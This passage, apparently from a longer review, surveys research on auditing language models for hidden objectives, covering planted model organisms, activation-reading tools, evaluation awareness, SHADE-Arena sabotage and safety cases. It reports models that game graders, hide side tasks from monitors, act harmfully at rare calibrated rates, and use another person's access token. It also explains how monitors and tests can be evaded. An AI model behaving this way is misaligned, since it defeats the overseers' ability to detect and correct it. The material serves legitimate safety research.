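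The scoring favours the auditing agent, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. It also can't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, which matters to anyone acting on the agent's reports.

### Evidence that the auditor does not use

Before these runs, Sheshadri and colleagues had developed the tools by checking whether their outputs contained useful evidence. Some tools passed this check but did not help the agent, which they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three reasons for it.

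First, the agent often neglected a good tool. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the opening words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. The versions with generated prompts worked better largely because another model did this work for the agent.

Tools could also distract the agent. When it received summaries from Petri, a program that tests models in long simulated conversations, it found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often. Honesty steering did more harm, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them.

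Finally, the agent could fail to form the right hypothesis even when it had the right evidence. One target cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

When the agent did follow the evidence, the gain could be large. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder. A low score for a tool therefore reflects both the tool and the agent using it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may need less help, so the ranking could change with a stronger auditor.

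### When the model misdescribes itself

A tool that reads a model's activations may appear to work when the auditor could have got the same information by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested for this by controlling how truthfully their models explained themselves. They trained 720 copies of a model with about 2 billion parameters to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. A third of the copies learned to explain the rule correctly, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite facts the rule didn't use.

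The auditor, again a language model, saw ten decisions and had to predict 90 more. It could also receive the output of one tool. If V is the explanation and W is the tool's output, the most that the tool can add to an ideal auditor's accuracy is

gain ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information that W gives about a new decision beyond what the input, the ten examples and V already give. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

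| Information given to the auditor | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
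| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when the model was truthful, but did slightly worse than not asking when it was misleading. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision, helped in all three cases. The other internal tools in the table did not reliably help in any of them.

Zhong and colleagues attributed the difference to what each tool measures. A model represents a car's colour whether or not colour affects its decision. In a sample of the car-buying models, the choice of fact being scored explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. An auditor therefore learns more from a tool that measures what affects the decision than from one that lists what the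 model represents.

Even relevance patching raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8% on rules that used four facts. It helped the auditor identify which facts mattered, but ten examples were too few for the auditor to work out how the rule combined them.

### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their models are artificial, but argue that a method that fails on a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Their argument depends on an objective being easier to find when it is planted than when it arises in ordinary training.

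There is some evidence for that assumption. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on that behaviour alone. Minder and colleagues found that this leaves readable traces in the activations, even when the model is processing unrelated text. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of training method affects an audit. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about 1 billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk were therefore unlikely to come from its strength.

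How hard a quirk was to find varied widely with the method used to plant it, but no method consistently produced the easiest or hardest quirks to find across quirks, tools and types of model. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training, often made it harder to find than short extra training did. Quirks were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating the answers of another model with the same quirk. A tool's success on one set of models with planted quirks may therefore depend on a training choice that nobody had considered important.

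Planting can also make an auditing tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. In one example, two models stated a planted false belief equally often, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself.

Wang and colleagues then re-examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanation. These scored 85.7% of the original model's level on a test of conversation and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. They retrained the models on the same rules using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of imitating examples. This restored much of what the models had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most,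 so damage to the models may explain some of its poor results in Pando.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over imitation, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

In one medical model with a planted age bias, setting q to 0.8 restored some of the model's medical accuracy and left the bias about as strong. They advise against mixing in ordinary conversations, which Minder and colleagues had suggested as a way to hide the traces of training. In the medical models, mixing made the reasoning look less natural, and there were almost no traces to hide.

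Better-preserved models were easier to audit in some cases and harder in others. The Jacobian lens revealed more of a planted racial bias in medical models with higher medical accuracy, but less of a planted gender bias in those that conversed better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show cause. They also warn that researchers could train models to score well on these measures of realism without making them more realistic.

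These studies give reason to doubt that planted objectives are an easy case. An auditor may succeed because of traces that a natural objective would not leave, or fail because of damage that a released model would not have. Planted models are still necessary, because nobody can measure an auditor's success rate without a known answer. Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, but all those models still have an objective that somebody could write down in advance. A natural objective might instead be a loose set of tendencies, like those of the maze network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

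### Tools that describe activations in words

Several recent tools describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In AuditBench, the oracle was among the best of the tools that examine a model's internals. On the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 14 out of 16. But researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, and nobody has a large set of such questions about hidden objectives.

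Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

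average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in this formula requires readable English. To get it, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, then penalised the first copy for departing too far from that style.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

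Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the new tool on the model that exploits reward-model errors. Agents with the tool found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and sometimes did so without any training data, which the human team had failed to do. The website Noqta reports a success rate of 12–15% with the tool, against less than 3% for the alternatives. If these second-hand figures are right, the tool was a clear improvement but still failed in most runs.

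The descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and check important findings with other methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the more basic objection that rebuilding an activation from a description shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second part could be false and would affect the score only as far as its wording changed the rebuilt activation.

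The researchers' own measurements support this objection. Removing a true claim about the input from a description increased the error most, but removing a false claim on a related subject increased it more than removing an unrelated one. The score therefore rewards a claim for being close to the truth even when it is wrong. The rate of false claims also stayed level during training.

Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evidence for the method does not depend on the score. In one test, the model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They edited the description of its activation to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme in about half of the trials. Šekrst and Geld reply that such edits show that an activation affects the output, but not whether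 it is a belief, an instruction or something else. They add that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden objectives, because a released model has no known answer to check against.

Their criticism of the score is correct, but the last point goes too far. A proposed objective implies predictions about behaviour, and an auditor can test those on any model. If a description suggests that a model aims for high scores from reward models, the auditor can invent a new reward-model error, tell the model about it and see whether the model exploits it. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose a similar check. Auditors would edit the part of a description that explains an activation, then test whether the model's behaviour changes as the edit predicts. They would label every untested explanation as a hypothesis. Auditors still cannot test for a hidden objective in this way if no description mentions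 it.

### Comparison with other models

An auditor can also look for what is unusual about a model by comparing it with others. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one shared set of features on four models from different developers. To audit a fifth model, they gave all five the same text and fitted a linear map D from the shared features z to the new model's activations h. The part that the map could not reproduce is the residual:

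r = h − Dz

The map can account for most of any feature that the other models share, such as politeness. A planted objective should remain in r, where a second autoencoder can search for it with less competition from ordinary features.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models, including advocacy of Ptolemy's astronomy and promotion of an invented dessert, Lunaria Mousse. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six repeated runs, three for each model. On one model, the best related feature ranked 12th with an ordinary autoencoder and ninth with a method that compares two models at a time. Suppressing the six most relevant directions in the residual reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of test answers to none, but it could also make the answers generic.

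Those rankings came from comparing answers that showed the planted objective with answers that did not. An auditor who could sort the answers this way would already know much of what they were trying to discover. The method is more useful for explaining a behaviour someone has noticed than for finding one nobody suspects.

An unusual feature is also not necessarily a fault. When Wu and Che compared the Chinese model Qwen2.5 with four Western models, the residual contained a group of features about emergency powers, media restrictions and public order. They present this as a difference from those four models, not a judgement of Qwen, and note that it might disappear if the comparison included models with a more similar background. Missing a real fault is harder to notice. If the reference models had all learned the same unwanted objective as the audited model, it would be among the shared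 features and would not appear in the residual.

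## Judging a frontier model whose true objectives are unknown

Auditors who search a model for a planted objective eventually learn whether they found it. The developers of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, have no known answer to check their conclusions against, but they must still decide whether to release it. They rely on tests, examination of the model's internals, the reasoning it writes down, and its behaviour in early use.

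### What clean tests can rule out

If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without a harmful action, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. For n such trials, the limit is roughly 3/n. A model near the 3 in 10,000 limit could still fail about 300 times in a million uses, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million such trials. Estimating the failure rate from the model's weights might one day cover rarer failures, but nobody can yet do this for a language model.

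The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, describes a test on 9,000 random requests from past programming work on Anthropic's own code. Anthropic ran them again with the new model and flagged no sabotage. That puts the rate of sabotage below about 1 in 3,000 if the check catches every case, but only below about 1 in 1,500 if it catches half.

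The trials must also be independent. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, another Claude model ran about 1,800 simulated investigations, but from only about 600 starting instructions, each used three times. If a behaviour never appeared in 1,800 independent trials, we could put its rate below about 1 in 600. If the repeats added no new information, the limit would be about 1 in 200.

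A model that wanted to do something harmful only once could also choose to act very rarely. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.5 could do this on request. The model had to output the word "BACKDOOR" at least once in a series of separate runs, but never in the tenth of them that counted as tests. It knew the number of runs but not which were tests, and it had no random number generator. If x is the chance that the word appears in none of the test runs, and every run is equally likely to contain it, then

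chance of success = x(1 − x⁹)

because there are nine times as many other runs. The best possible value is about 70%, which a model reaches in 1,000 runs by acting with a probability of about 2.6 in 1,000 each time. Opus 4.5 succeeded 63.3% of the time with 1,000 runs when it could reason privately first, so it came close to this ceiling. Without private reasoning, it failed at all but trivially small numbers of runs. Anthropic found that reassuring, since monitors can normally read the model's reasoning. The same test gave no useful answer for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic did not think it had brought out the model's full ability, and it had no replacement ready.

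### When a model recognises the test

The bound on the failure rate also assumes that tests resemble use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested, can break this assumption. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves in use. If it recognises 90% of 10,000 tests, only 1,000 are informative, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no bound on its failure rate in use.

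How often a model mentions being in a test is a poor measure of how well it recognises tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic published the findings. Without written reasoning, the model mentioned testing in 12.7% of runs, compared with 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when the institute asked the models to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 was two to three percentage points more accurate than Sonnet 4.5.

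Readings of a model's internals also give higher rates of test awareness than its text does. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be being tested.

Researchers disagree about how alarming this is. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, who finds it increasingly hard to distinguish a model that is "genuinely aligned" from one that is "merely responding to the test". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind replies that artificial tests share features that any capable model would recognise. Krier is probably right about the cause, which suggests making tests more realistic. UK AISI built a test environment with routine coding sessions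 that models struggled to tell from real ones. But a result from an unrealistic test is equally hard to interpret whether the model is scheming or has simply noticed that the test is artificial.

The opposite mistake is also dangerous: a model that reliably behaves well when it knows its actions have real effects can still do damage if it mistakes a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models were told that their cybersecurity evaluations were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

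Anthropic then searched its transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is some evidence that the search works, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. It is weaker evidence that the search would catch incidents unlike those four.

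### Suppressing the representation of a test

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, removing that recognition should change its behaviour. Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.5. Researchers recorded the model's activations on a sentence describing an assistant undergoing testing, then on a similar sentence about an ordinary conversation. The difference gives a direction v, scaled here to length 1, which they subtracted from the activations in the middle layer as the model ran:

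h′ = h − 0.25 · m · v

Here m is the average size of the activations at that layer. Subtracting much more made the output strange. The researchers also tried other pairs of sentences and several sparse autoencoder features related to testing, and suppressed random features as a control.

In the simulated investigations, Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less and its misaligned behaviour rose modestly. Random features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the rise probably came from disturbing the model rather than from reducing its awareness of the test. In a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, some of the test-related directions slightly increased misaligned actions, while the random ones did not. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing affected Opus 4.5 less than it had affected Sonnet 4.5, and that Opus 4.5 would still behave substantially better than the older Opus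 4.1 even if it were much less aware of being tested.

The effect was clearer in Opus 4.6. Suppressing the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly the model's willingness to help people who wanted to misuse it. Suppressing control directions, such as one that distinguishes a train arriving from a train leaving, had much smaller effects. In the blackmail scenario and two similar tests, misaligned actions stayed near zero.

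Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increased cooperation with misuse. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more readily in real use than the tests suggest. Or it may recognise misuse partly by judging whether a request is a test, in which case the same judgement would also guard against misuse in real use. Mowshowitz suggests the second explanation should not be hard to test. One way would be to measure whether the testing direction is active when real users attempt misuse.

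The suppression was also incomplete. Anthropic applied an activation oracle to 50 random tokens from each transcript of the blackmail scenario. Its output often indicated awareness that the model did not state, and suppression reduced this substantially but did not eliminate it. Stated awareness fell further than unstated awareness, but both fell, so Mowshowitz's interpretation that suppression drives awareness underground overstates the result.

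The amount of awareness that remained under suppression is uncertain, because a transcript counted as aware if the oracle's answer on any one of the 50 tokens suggested it. If the oracle gave independent false positives on just 2% of tokens, it would flag about 64% of transcripts from a model with no awareness. The absolute rates therefore mean little without a measured error rate. The fall under suppression is more informative, since the same rule applied before and after.

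### Reading signs of concealment

Anthropic also examined the internals of Opus 4.5 to explain one case of apparent dishonesty. An automated auditor had given an early version of the model fake search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model ignored them and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field, as if the search had returned nothing unusual.

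A sparse autoencoder with about 3 million features gave a possible explanation. When the model read the results, a feature for *prompt injection* (text planted to take control of a model that reads it) was active. Just before the reply, a feature for ignoring such attacks became active. Anthropic had trained the model to disregard such suspicious material, and therefore attributed the omission to that training rather than to a wish to protect the company.

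However, a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active, as it was in other transcripts where the model silently ignored an injection. Training had apparently taught the model a useful habit that it represented as concealment. Anthropic thought this could have led to more worrying behaviour in later models if unnoticed. An auditor who read only the reply would have seen a false summary and couldn't have told which of these explanations was right.

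Feature labels can also mislead, because finding what a model represents doesn't show what it is trying to do. The same was true of the cheese channels in the maze network. In Opus 4.5, a feature for fraud or deception became active when users asked the model to play a human character in a harmless exercise. The activity might have reflected a check for whether the role was deceptive, or it might have meant that the model represented the role-play as deception. Anthropic could not rule out the second possibility.

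The findings for Mythos Preview were more serious because the features accompanied real rule-breaking. *Section 4a* of the online summary reports that representations of concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic still found no coherent misaligned goals. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware these were transgressions. Both findings are compatible with a model that breaks rules to finish its task and has no further aim, but they count against the more reassuring explanation that it misunderstood the rules.

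### What written reasoning can show

Many models write a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. If the text contains a harmful plan, investigators learn about a motive they could otherwise only infer from the model's actions. The text may not reveal the whole motive, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be inaccurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding 36 and 59 by the method taught in school when it had used a different one.

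In a test called SHADE-Arena, experimenters tell a model to complete a normal task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, another model that reads its reasoning and actions. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 74% of runs, and Opus 4.6 in only 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of runs, significantly more often than earlier models. When it had a scratchpad that the monitor could not read, it succeeded in 46%.

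Anthropic still considers Opus 4.6 unlikely to carry out significant sabotage without often being obvious about it. Because the experimenters asked for sabotage, these figures measure the model's ability to sabotage, not whether it would choose to. But the fall from 74% to 26% between consecutive models makes a clean chain of thought from Opus 4.6 weaker evidence than one from its predecessor.

A model might also hide information in the wording of an innocent-looking text. To check for this, Anthropic retrained early versions of both Opus models on their own mathematical reasoning, and separately on paraphrases of it. Paraphrasing should destroy most hidden codes, yet the models trained on paraphrases solved competition problems about as well as those trained on the original reasoning. This is good evidence that the models don't need a code to do mathematics. Mowshowitz objects that a model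 has nothing to hide in a mathematics problem, so the test can't rule out a code that appears only when the model has something to hide.

A model's reasoning can be unfaithful without any plan to deceive. On about 1% of the science and mathematics questions in its training, Opus 4.5 reasoned to one answer and then gave another. Anthropic believes the model had memorised the expected answers to these questions. The reasoning was readable and looked sincere, but it didn't show what caused the final answer.

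In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the model's written reasoning as a good reflection of what it does next, but also reports concerning hints related to evaluation awareness. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in this reasoning about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. A tool that decodes the model's activations found signs of exploiting the grader in about 0.5% of episodes, and signs of thinking about a grader at all in about 5%. The comparison is loose, because the tool can be wrong and Anthropic considered some of the 0.5% harmless. Still, someone who read only the written reasoning would probably have underestimated how often the model was thinking about its score.

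Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable by training on it. If they penalise the model for writing down a harmful plan, it may learn to keep the plan without writing it down. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise the content of reasoning during reinforcement learning, although a technical error caused it to do so in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes.

### Who judges the model

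Other Claude models gathered or processed most of this evidence. For Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conducted the investigations, scored the transcripts and summarised several hundred thousand training episodes. People could not read so much text, but a judge from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it judges. Two judges that each miss 10% of bad transcripts would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they made the same errors.

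Anthropic checks whether its judges favour transcripts labelled as Claude's. According to *Section 4b* of the online summary, the bias was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This check doesn't rule out shared errors, since a judge can treat every label equally and still miss the same problem in every transcript. The Opus 4.5 system card describes a more relevant check, in which Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second investigator in 362 additional scenarios and averaged the scores of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The preview version of Opus 4.5 still compared well with other developers' models, so its good results don't depend entirely on Claude's scores.

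Outside testers are more independent, but they have had little time. UK AISI had eight days with an early version of Opus 4.5 and, as Mowshowitz points out, three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 that it did not reach a formal assessment in the time available. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by Opus 4.5, but warned that it had tested a limited set of scenarios and that evaluation awareness complicated the results.

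Anthropic nevertheless judged both Opus models "very unlikely" to pose a significant risk of catastrophe through deliberate sabotage. It judged Opus 4.5 without a full safety analysis, arguing that most of an earlier report on Opus 4 still applied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, relies on a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Such comparisons save work and are reasonable when little has changed. But any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the next, and a new model can have a different fault even if it is no more capable overall.

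Early use can expose faults that the tests missed. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6, which lacked permission to submit code, found and used an access token that it recognised as someone else's. After observations like this, Anthropic wrote new tests for overeager behaviour. With Mythos Preview, it introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main means of control.

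### Building a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Developers have to state each premise their conclusion depends on, so critics can challenge specific steps in the argument.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, its policy required it to argue that any model able to fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher was either well enough aligned or well enough monitored. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has much of the structure of a safety case. It sets out a threat model and specific routes to harm, then presents evidence about training and about relevant abilities, including opaque reasoning and keeping secrets.

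A safety case for the claim "this model has no hidden harmful objective" would need at least the premises below.

| Premise | Best available evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The developers have described the harmful objectives that matter | Threat models with specific routes to harm | An objective that nobody thought to describe |
| An audit would have found such an objective | Success rates on planted objectives | Natural objectives may be harder to find |
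| The model behaves in use as it does in tests | Suppressed test awareness, repeated real requests, monitored internal use | Awareness that remains after suppression, and harmful acts too rare to appear |
| A harmful plan would show in the text or the activations | SHADE-Arena, paraphrased reasoning, feature monitoring | Plans that the model doesn't write down and no tool has a label for |
| The judges score transcripts correctly | Human review of flagged cases, judges from other developers | Errors that all the judges share |
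| The released model matches the one tested | Repeated tests on successive versions | Outside testers often receive an early version |

The second premise is the weakest. Suppose a developer initially gives a 10% probability to a hidden harmful objective, and an audit then finds nothing. If the audit catches 58% of such objectives, the rate for the best tool on AuditBench's planted ones, and never raises a false alarm, the probability becomes

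(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

If the audit catches 20% of natural objectives, the probability falls only to 8.2%. Nobody has measured the real detection rate. Repeating the audit helps less than it would if the results were independent, because a tool that misses an objective once will often miss it again. A mathematical proof could replace some of this evidence, but nobody can write "harmful objective" as a formula over a language model's inputs and outputs.

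Developers can make a stronger case for a narrower claim, for example that a model with certain permissions and monitoring is unlikely to do serious damage before someone stops it. They don't need to know the model's objectives to make this case. They can base it on experiments that ask the model to try to act unnoticed and to get past the safeguards. The case applies only to those permissions and that monitoring, and developers have to repeat the experiments with each new model, because a monitor that catches one model may miss its more capable successor.
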